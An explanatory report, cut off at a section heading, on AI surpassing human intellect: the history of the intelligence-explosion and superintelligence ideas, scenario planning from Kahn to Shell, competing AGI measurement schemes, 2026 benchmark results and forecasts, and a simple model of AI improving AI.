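# AI surpassing human intellect as a turning point in history, and how scenario planning prepares for it

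## Background: where the two ideas come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive work at least as well as people do, across a wide range of fields. Sources differ on the exact threshold. For example, a single system might keep a company's accounts and do its legal work as well as its current staff. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans, or whole organisations of them, in almost every cognitive field. A system that could do better research than a large drug company would qualify if it did about as well in nearly every other kind of mental work. Beating every meteorologist at predicting the weather is not enough, because that is only one field. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, which El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) criticise in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* The confusion matters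 for forecasts, because a prediction of AGI by 2030 does not specify when superintelligence would follow.

Many writers hold that the transition, the period in which AI goes from below human ability to above it across most fields, would be one of the decisive turns in human history. Nobody can rehearse the transition, so this report also covers scenario planning, the practice of describing several different ways the future could go and testing plans against each. The two ideas developed separately, the first among mathematicians and philosophers and the second among Cold War defence analysts and oil-company economists. The sections below cover the evidence for and against the claims about AI, then the planning methods.

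### From the last invention to superintelligence

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The mathematician I. J. Good described how machines could pull ahead in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

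That last remark holds only if the machine is "docile enough" to explain to its makers how they can control it, a condition that later retellings, such as El Louadi and Ben Romdhane's, tend to omit. Good was still hopeful. He opens the paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would exist by the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his guess that the machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry has proved much more accurate.

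Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had been writing about the same prospect since a 1983 magazine column. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) added a name, a range of dates and an argument from evolution. John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, though apparently with ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge argued that animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads first and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals, and Vinge thought present ways of predicting would stop working after that change. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is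 now four years away.

Vinge also described what would happen if his prediction failed. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of a brain by a factor of ten billion. Performance curves would then begin to flatten in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful machines in which nothing ever "woke up". That flattening did not happen. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. This removes one of Vinge's reasons for doubt, but it does not show that the rest of his argument holds.

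The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the field its current word for any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Its larger contribution was to examine the condition that Good had mentioned in only half a sentence. In an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom recalls two aims for the book. One was to draw attention to the idea that success in AI would arguably be the most important event in human history and could bring an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. The other was to divide the "control problem" of how to keep such a system doing what people want into pieces small enough for academics to work on.

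Bostrom also helped to collect expert opinion while writing the book. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which respondents estimated when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was a 50% chance by 2040. Respondents then estimated how soon after that point machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions, and the median was a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. The typical respondent therefore expected superintelligence but doubted that it would follow quickly. The sample is skewed, however, because 115 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller, Bostrom or both had organised or hosted. The most-cited AI researchers, surveyed separately, gave lower medians of 5% within two years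 and 50% within thirty.

### Size, speed and permanence

Calling something a turning point implies that the change is very large, fast by historical standards, and lasting. A change can have some of these properties without the others. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single night in September 1967, and the change lasted, but it was too small to mark a new era. The oil shock of 1973 was large and took only months, but a glut in the 1980s reversed much of the price rise.

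The Industrial Revolution was a large and lasting change, and the countries that industrialised have not gone back to living mainly off the land. But it was slow. Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine pumping water from a mine in 1712, and James Watt patented a much better design in 1769. The first railway to run steam trains between two cities, Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. Four or five generations separate 1712 from 1830, and most people who lived through the middle of that period would have noticed no single turning point.

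The founding texts stress different parts of the claim. Good mainly emphasises speed, describing a chain of machines designing machines. Vinge also claims that the change will be large, comparing it to the rise of human life on Earth, and expects it to be faster than any technical revolution so far. Bostrom adds permanence by focusing on existential risk, because extinction cannot be undone. Evidence for one of these does little to support the others. For example, a machine that proves a famous theorem shows that AI has reached a high level in mathematics, but not how many years hospitals or building firms will need to reorganise around it.

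Some recent writing has moved away from the idea of a single jump when AGI arrives. Genewein and colleagues think it may be more accurate to expect a series of large changes as AI speeds up one field of science and technology after another. They compare this most closely to mechanical industrialisation. If the cost of running today's AI falls fourfold each year, a job that takes a billion dollars of computing now would take just under a thousand dollars in ten years, and mental work of that kind would become a commodity even if the most advanced systems stopped improving. They also allow for the sceptical view that AI will be a "normal technology", with effects no bigger than the internet's and slow enough for societies to adapt. The disagreement is mainly about the size and speed of the effects, and many sceptics would accept that they will last.

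### Kahn and the use of invented histories

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, appeared in *Futures*. In 1970 the same journal had published a piece from Herman Kahn's Hudson Institute on the business environment of the coming decade. Most histories of scenario planning begin with Kahn. He started in the late 1940s as a physicist and mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the American military, and left in 1961 to found Hudson (Hudson Institute, *Herman Kahn*).

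RAND's analysts liked to compare thousands of possible weapon systems on fast computers, under idealised conditions, and pick the best. Kahn mocked this habit. Fosbrook's (2017) archival history, *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, traces Kahn's doubts to a survey of methods he wrote with Irwin Mann in the mid-1950s, in which they distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. "Statistical" uncertainty concerns random variation, such as how many missiles in a hundred will misfire, and can be handled mathematically. "Real" uncertainty, which calculation cannot settle, arises where people start from different assumptions and want different things, for instance where they value civilian and military lives differently.

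Planners now use the term "deep uncertainty", which is similar to Kahn's second kind, for situations in which people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. An insurer can price the risk of house fires from past fires. But how people will earn a living twenty years after AGI is deeply uncertain, because there are no past cases to count and the answer may be something nobody has thought of yet.

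Kahn wrote scenarios to study such questions. According to Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024), the word reached RAND through Leo Rosten, a screenwriter who also worked there. In Hollywood it had meant the outline of a proposed film. Kahn and Anthony Wiener explained the technique in *The Year 2000* (1967), in a passage that Hudson Institute's *the use of scenarios* reproduces. A scenario describes in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. For example, it might describe how a border incident grows, decision by decision, into a nuclear exchange. Writing one forces the analyst to deal with details that an abstract argument can skip, and shows where somebody could have chosen differently. Kahn and Wiener also valued scenarios as artificial case histories for subjects with few or no real ones.

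Critics objected that scenarios could be so far from reality as to mislead. Defenders replied that scenarios are not predictions, and that nobody can be sure an imagined future is unrealistic before the real one arrives. They valued plausibility but said planners should also consider implausible cases, since real events often look implausible even afterwards. This defence is reasonable, but it also makes a scenario hard to fault. Kahn and Wiener conceded in passing that scenarios dramatise the possibilities they cover and may do little or nothing for the ones they leave out, which is a more practical weakness.

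### Wack, Shell and the oil shock

A forecast states what will happen, ideally with a probability and a date. Good, for example, gave better-than-even odds that an ultraintelligent machine would be built by the end of the twentieth century, a forecast that could be checked in 2001 and was wrong. Shell also relied on forecasts. From 1965 its Unified Planning Machinery mapped the company's whole chain of activity, from the well to the petrol station, six years ahead, assuming that existing trends would continue. Studies that looked as far as 2000 contradicted that assumption and pointed to a market in which sellers of oil would hold the power and prices would jump.

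In *Scenarios*, Pierre Wack (1985) described from the inside what Shell did next. Wack, an economist at Shell's French company, knew Kahn's work and tried it out there. His team combined two open questions, how much natural gas would be available and whether France would liberalise its oil market, into four futures, but these suggested only obvious and conflicting strategies. A more polished set for Shell's top managers was no more useful. These managers would stake $5 million or $50 million on a well that might be dry, but in drilling they could rely on geological theory, comparable sites and familiar ways to spread the risk. The scenarios presented them with uncertainty and gave them no similar basis for judging it.

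The planners therefore looked for what Wack called predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, one can say with confidence that something extraordinary will happen at Benares about a week later. In the oil market, many of these elements were already in place. Import needs were rising steeply and spare capacity was running out. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, which gave it good reason to leave oil in the ground.

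In September 1972 Wack's group showed top management two families of scenarios. In the first, supply broke down around 1975, when a price agreement with the producing countries came up for renegotiation. The second described what would have to happen for Shell to keep expanding. One scenario in this family depended on three very unlikely conditions. First, every oil region had to yield the necessary reserves, and Shell's own exploration staff gave each a 30% chance of doing so. If there were only three regions and their outcomes were independent, the chance of all three succeeding would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3%. Second, producing countries had to pump as much as consumers wanted. Third, no war or accident could ever create a need for spare oil. According to Wack, the second family did the most to win the managers' attention because it undermined assumptions that many of them relied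 on.

Even so, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the material. Wack concluded that even a good document was little use unless it changed how managers saw the world. The 1973 scenarios were meant to do that, and used a river chart in which the company passed from calm water into "the rapids". The oil embargo came that October, about two years earlier than the date in the 1972 scenarios.

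Wack argued that forecasts are often right because one year often resembles the last, so people learn to trust them and are still relying on them when conditions change. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack did not believe that better forecasting techniques would solve this problem. He meant scenarios to help managers understand the forces at work, so that they would recognise a break from the past when it came and respond in their own part of the business without waiting for orders.

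The Shell story supports this less firmly than its fame suggests. By 1973 Wack's team regarded the price rise as certain and treated only its timing, its size and people's reactions as open. They had made a forecast and built scenarios around it. The forecast was good, but it is weak evidence of how the method performs where nobody can find a predetermined element as solid as the Saudi budget. Fosbrook notes that the accounts come mostly from Shell insiders and from a business press with an interest in promoting management gurus, and considers a direct link between the scenarios and Shell's financial success questionable. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, find that Shell's later scenarios, though perhaps less brilliant, had far deeper impact because senior leaders had more ownership of them. According to an article in Harvard Business Review (2013),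 Shell's approach was never really about predicting the future. That fits poorly with a reputation based on the 1973 forecast.

### What could happen and what should

Scholars still disagree about what counts as a scenario, and *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) describes considerable confusion within the field. In this report, a scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go. Planners use it to test their plans and need not think it likely. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice as writing a small set of contrasting scenarios.

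Exploratory scenarios describe what could happen. One might follow two rival countries that reach AGI within a month of each other, and trace what each government does next. (Wack used "exploratory" more narrowly, for early drafts meant to build understanding but not yet to guide action.) Normative scenarios start from a future that somebody wants, such as a 2045 in which most people share in the wealth that AI produces, and work out the steps that would lead there. Kahn knew both kinds by 1963, when a Hudson report for the Pentagon's research agency listed working backwards from a desired future among the ways to construct a scenario. A reader can check whether the events in an exploratory scenario could follow from each other, and how a given plan would work if they did. A normative scenario raises a debate about values first, because people who agree on every fact about AI may still want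 different futures.

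## How one would know that AI has surpassed human intellect

A scenario in which two rival countries reach AGI assumes that someone could tell when they had, but no test for AGI is generally accepted. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists more than a dozen proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to holding down an ordinary job. They give different answers largely because they compare machines with different people, on different ranges of work.

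### Which people, and how many tasks

Whether AI has surpassed human intellect depends on which humans it is compared with. A typical adult has never studied law, so an AI system that drafts contracts can easily beat that person and still do worse than a newly qualified solicitor. To beat the best expert in each field, it would have to outdo a leading lawyer at contracts, a leading physician at diagnosis and so on, which no single person could do. A large organisation is even harder to beat, because it can divide a problem among thousands of specialists who check each other's work. Genewein and colleagues use that comparison for superintelligence.

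The range of tasks matters as much. The program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, but it is not considered AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition and still fail at a large minority of jobs. If the definition said "all" instead of "most", a single exception could delay the date of AGI by decades.

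### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, reviews nine definitions of AGI and then proposes a scale. The scale considers only what a system can do, so it leaves out consciousness, which nobody yet knows how to measure. A system that could do a doctor's work would count even if it were never deployed, for instance because the law kept it out of hospitals. The system does not need physical skills, but it must be able to learn new tasks and recognise when to ask for help.

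The scale rates a system on performance, meaning how it ranks against people, and on generality, which is either narrow (a clearly defined task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks). Above the lowest level, the scale compares systems only with adults who have the relevant skill, so someone who cannot read English would not count in a test of English writing. Morris and colleagues gave the examples below in January 2024.

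| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
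| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches across a broad range of tasks, even if it does better on some of them. The leading language models of 2023 already wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they were only Emerging across the whole range of tasks. Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI fits most older definitions best, while OpenAI's threshold of replacing labour is closer to Virtuoso. Two people can therefore use "AGI" to mean levels that are two steps apart.

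Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, report that the systems of about 2024 were still only Emerging on this scale. They replace the choice between narrow and general with five grades of generality, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents as a criticism of the original scheme. A more practical difficulty is that Morris and colleagues had no standard set of tasks. They describe their placements as approximations, based on published descriptions and experience of using the systems.

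*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), begins to fill that gap. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would test a system on each faculty with tasks that its developers had never seen. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each one.

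So far Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only for three hypothetical systems, and they find large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They have also changed the comparison group, so a percentile in the new scheme can't be converted into one of the old levels. For example, a program that beats 90% of school leavers at writing code may rank below most professional programmers.

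### A percentage score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with one well-educated adult and scores it from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI. The score covers ten broad abilities, worth 10% each, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each broad ability is divided into smaller ones. Mathematics, for example, consists of arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, at 2% each. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, earned 2%, 1%, 0%, 1% and 0% for these, or 4% in all. GPT-5, from 2025, earned the full 10%.

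| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

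Neither model could store new memories. One sample question asks the system to describe the main conflict in a film that the user showed it the previous weekend. People work around this by giving a model long documents at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", because strong working memory compensates for a weakness elsewhere, and they expect the workaround to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. They also warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

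The scoring depends partly on judgement. Anyone can grade a system by hand, two graders may disagree, and equal weights are one of many options. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that a developer cannot pass by picking favourable tests, but notes that it does not settle whether a system that performs only when prompted should qualify. A forum post, *a bad definition of agi*, argues that language models lack something that most people have but nobody has yet managed to define. It imagines a hairdresser who gives a customer exactly the cut requested and then remarks that it looks awful.

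Hendrycks and colleagues list no model after GPT-5 on their project page, so the 57% score is for a system more than a year old. In October 2025, they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

### One system, several verdicts

Both schemes have to account for AI systems that are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, which writers often call "jagged". The result then depends heavily on how the scores for different tasks are combined. Suppose, for example, that 1.0 is the level of a good expert, and a system scores 1.4 in mathematics, 1.2 in programming, 1.0 in contract law, 0.7 in medical diagnosis and 0.4 in managing a building project.

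The system is well above expert level in its best field, exactly at it in its median field, contract law, and far below it in its weakest. Its mean score is 4.7 ÷ 5 = 0.94, just short of expert level. Whether the system has surpassed experts, matched them or fallen short therefore depends on which of these measures is used.

Small changes in how the scores are averaged can reverse the conclusion. If the evaluator counts mathematics twice because it is useful in many other fields, the mean is 6.1 ÷ 6, or about 1.02. Raising the mathematics score from 1.4 to 1.7 brings the plain mean to exactly 1.0, even though the AI does no better on the building project. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to ordinary averages because they hide weak abilities in this way. A geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, is more sensitive to low scores and gives 0.86.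 On the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' table, it would give GPT-5 zero, because one of the model's memory scores is zero.

The right way to judge whether AI has surpassed human intellect depends on why someone is asking. A mathematician looking for a proof needs the system to be strong only in mathematics. A firm that wants to hand over an entire building project needs the system to have every essential skill, so the weakest of these determines whether it can do the project, unless a person can supply that skill.

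### The evidence in late 2026

The evaluation group METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR finds out how long skilled people need for each task in a set, runs AI models on the same tasks, and estimates each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

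A 27-hour task takes a person more than three working days, but the model may finish it much faster. The model also fails half the tasks of that length, so a firm that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred would have to give it shorter ones. The tasks behind the 27-hour figure are mostly in software and have checkable answers, so the figure gives little idea of how well a model would run a school. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually do at least as well as the skilled people who tried them.

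In parts of mathematics, AI has passed the best experts. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can break down in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Human specialists had left both problems open, so on these problems AI did better than everyone who had tried. However, the AGI Society points out that the Navier–Stokes proof came from an unreleased OpenAI model, while the public model GPT-6 Astra helped to formalise and verify it. An evaluator who credited Astra with the discovery would be attributing the abilities of two systems to one.

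Progress on unfamiliar problems has been more sudden. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like puzzles in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. Its creator, François Chollet, said in spring 2026 that even top models scored below 1%, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By July GPT-5.6 had reached 7.8%, which Alberto's newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described as about twenty times the previous model's score but still very low by human standards. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, with two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

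The scores differ because of the software around the model. For the lower score, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. For the higher one, OpenAI's own interface also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage without this help. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its tools, though they admit that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. In both cases, the puzzles have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike ordinary life.

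Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, though.

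One employer's work is a small sample, but it includes choices that benchmark designers often make in advance, such as which result deserves a reader's attention. The seventeen-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores suggests that those choices matter.

### Whether human-level AI is already here

Some people think the question is out of date. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGI. As Morris and colleagues summarise their case, generality is the essential property of AGI, and these models could discuss a huge range of subjects, work in several languages and pick up a new task from a few examples. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that in a couple of years people will date the creation of AGI to about that time and perhaps to that model, according to Live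 Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived.

These announcements have a serious argument behind them. A definition of general intelligence that requires expert skill in every field is too strict, since no person meets it and an accountant who cannot diagnose an illness is still generally intelligent. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent critics of moving the threshold towards superintelligence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the same habit, reporting that the news attracted little attention when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025.

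The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus prefers a list of ten very different tasks that he drew up with Miles Brundage, and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of Marcus's requirements look more like superintelligence. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, asks for less. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, he expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Morris and colleagues had already answered Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that a model that is unreliable at coding or arithmetic is not yet good enough, however many subjects it covers.

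Astra's benchmark results do not establish whether it has surpassed human intellect. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well AI operates a computer. Without human scores on the same tasks, these figures do not show whether Astra outperforms people. ARC Prize, which does have human scores for comparison, calls Astra meaningful progress but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

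Much of this dispute is about whether the best systems have moved from Emerging to Competent on the scale in *Levels of AGI*. Epoch's findings are evidence that they have not reached Competent in research work, but this evidence is not decisive because Epoch's employees may well be better than the median researcher. The case that AI has reached Virtuoso, the level closest to the standard in OpenAI's charter, is much weaker. A Virtuoso system would match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of work, but the models Epoch tested fell short of one employer's normal standard.

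### What the forecasts are forecasting

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In a survey one year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164.

The 69 years between the two dates are hard to justify. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better than people, they should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and staff checked, says that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. That would be a good reason for a long delay, because firms take time to adopt machines, but the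 questionnaire told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases.

The wording probably accounts for some of the gap. People asked about tasks may picture a very capable computer, while people asked about all occupations may picture the last surgeon or plumber to be replaced. Sarma and colleagues report that presenting the same milestone differently can move answers by ten to fifteen years, but that leaves more than fifty years unexplained. Many respondents apparently had no settled view, which is a reason to treat 2047 with nearly as much caution as 2116.

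More recent forecasts use different milestones. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. Both figures assume that AI reaches the milestone this century. The milestone excludes most manual work, so it is easier to reach than the full automation of labour, but AI must still succeed in every desk job. The panel answered before GPT-6 Astra appeared.

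According to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power give central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. Forecasts have moved earlier under every method the RAND report covers, although the forecasters see much of the same news and can share the same mistakes. Differences in definition explain only part of the remaining disagreement, because people in the same organisation looking at the same data still reach very different dates.

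### Whether the crossing has a date

The point at which AI surpasses human intellect has a date only if people agree beforehand on the comparison, the tasks and the rule for combining the scores. Suppose an invented AI system has scores for five tasks, and all five rise by 20% a year. Its mathematics score passed expert level almost two years ago, its mean score will pass that level in about four months, and its score for managing building projects will pass it in five years. The whole transition takes nearly seven years, and an observer could defend several dates within it.

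AI's abilities improve at different rates, so the point at which it surpasses people is much clearer for some abilities than for others. According to ARC Prize, by September 2026 a model had solved one set of puzzles more efficiently than the median human player, a few months after the best models could solve almost none of them. Nobody could date so precisely when AI became better than people at research, because the people who judge research disagree about what makes it good. A specific measure therefore gives planners a better signal to act on than the term AGI.

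Outsiders may also learn late that AI has surpassed human intellect. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model it had not released. A date based on public systems therefore shows only when outsiders could first test for an ability, which the laboratory's models may already have had for months.

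## AI that improves AI: the argument for a sudden rise

A laboratory that keeps its best model private can still use it to build the next one. If the next model is a better researcher, it can help build an even better one, and AI could improve much faster than human researchers alone could improve it. This is the intelligence explosion that Good described in a few sentences. Later writers have split his idea into premises, turned it into equations and tried to measure the number that those equations mainly depend on.

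### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
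3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Every line of Chalmers's argument is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. For Chalmers, "before long" can mean centuries and "soon after" can mean decades, so his conclusion is compatible with a slow rise.

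He gives two reasons for the premise that there will be AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so engineers could in principle copy it. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to produce it too. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI before 2040, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Copying a brain neuron by neuron is not obviously extendible, because a more accurate copy of an average brain would still have average intelligence. Machine learning is probably extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which makes the step to AI+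 more plausible.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is the most disputed. It rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after a hundred generations intelligence is nearly 14,000 times its starting level. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started. Chalmers thinks the gains might well grow, because small differences between people can have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But this is only one case, and Turing drew on the work of many other people.

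Chalmers also restates the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity, which makes it more useful for AI systems with very uneven abilities. This version needs only an ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others people care about. If programming and diplomacy are only loosely linked, programming might improve explosively while diplomacy barely changes. Chalmers expects enough links for an explosion to be interesting, but calls their extent an open question. If the explosion fails to happen, he thinks the most likely reason is that people or machines choose not to continue.

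### A model of the feedback loop

Chalmers does not work out how long each step would take. A simple model can. Let K be all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far, and let S be the quality of the software, meaning how much research it can do on a fixed stock of chips. The model assumes that

S = K^r

where r is the number of times S doubles when K doubles once. If r is 2, for example, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as good. Once AI does all the research, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to the quality of the software:

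dK/dt = cS = cK^r

where c is a constant. The time that K takes to double from a starting value K₀ is the integral of dK/(cK^r) from K₀ to 2K₀. Writing K as K₀x turns this into K₀^(1−r) multiplied by an integral from 1 to 2 that does not involve K₀. Starting from 2K₀ instead therefore multiplies the time by 2^(1−r).

The same result follows without calculus. Each doubling of K requires twice as much new effort as the one before, but AI supplies that effort 2^r times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2 ÷ 2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the last. The doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

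| Doubling of K | Months at r = 1.5 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 12 | 14.8 |
| 3rd | 6.0 | 12 | 18.2 |
| 5th | 3.0 | 12 | 27.6 |
| 10th | 0.5 | 12 | 78.0 |
| **All ten** | **39.7** | **120** | **363.4** |

At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is 12 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. At r = 0.7, each takes 1.23 times as long as the last, so ten doublings take thirty years. The software still improves without limit at r = 0.7, but too slowly to be called an explosion.

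No real system could follow the r = 1.5 curve to its end. The 21st doubling would take less than nine hours and the 31st about sixteen minutes, which is too little time to train a large model or find out whether a new idea works. A fixed stock of chips can also perform only so many operations a second, however good the software. As software approaches that limit, r must fall. If it fell from 1.5 to 0.7 after five doublings, the doubling time would gradually lengthen from about three months, and the curve would be S-shaped.

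In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to past world population growth and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. On that day the world had a little over eight billion people. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses the case to argue that a period of accelerating growth is poor evidence that the acceleration will last. Still, the population more than doubled between 1960 and 2026. Growth that falls far short of infinity can still be very large, and the size of any rise in AI capability depends heavily on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

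### Estimates of r

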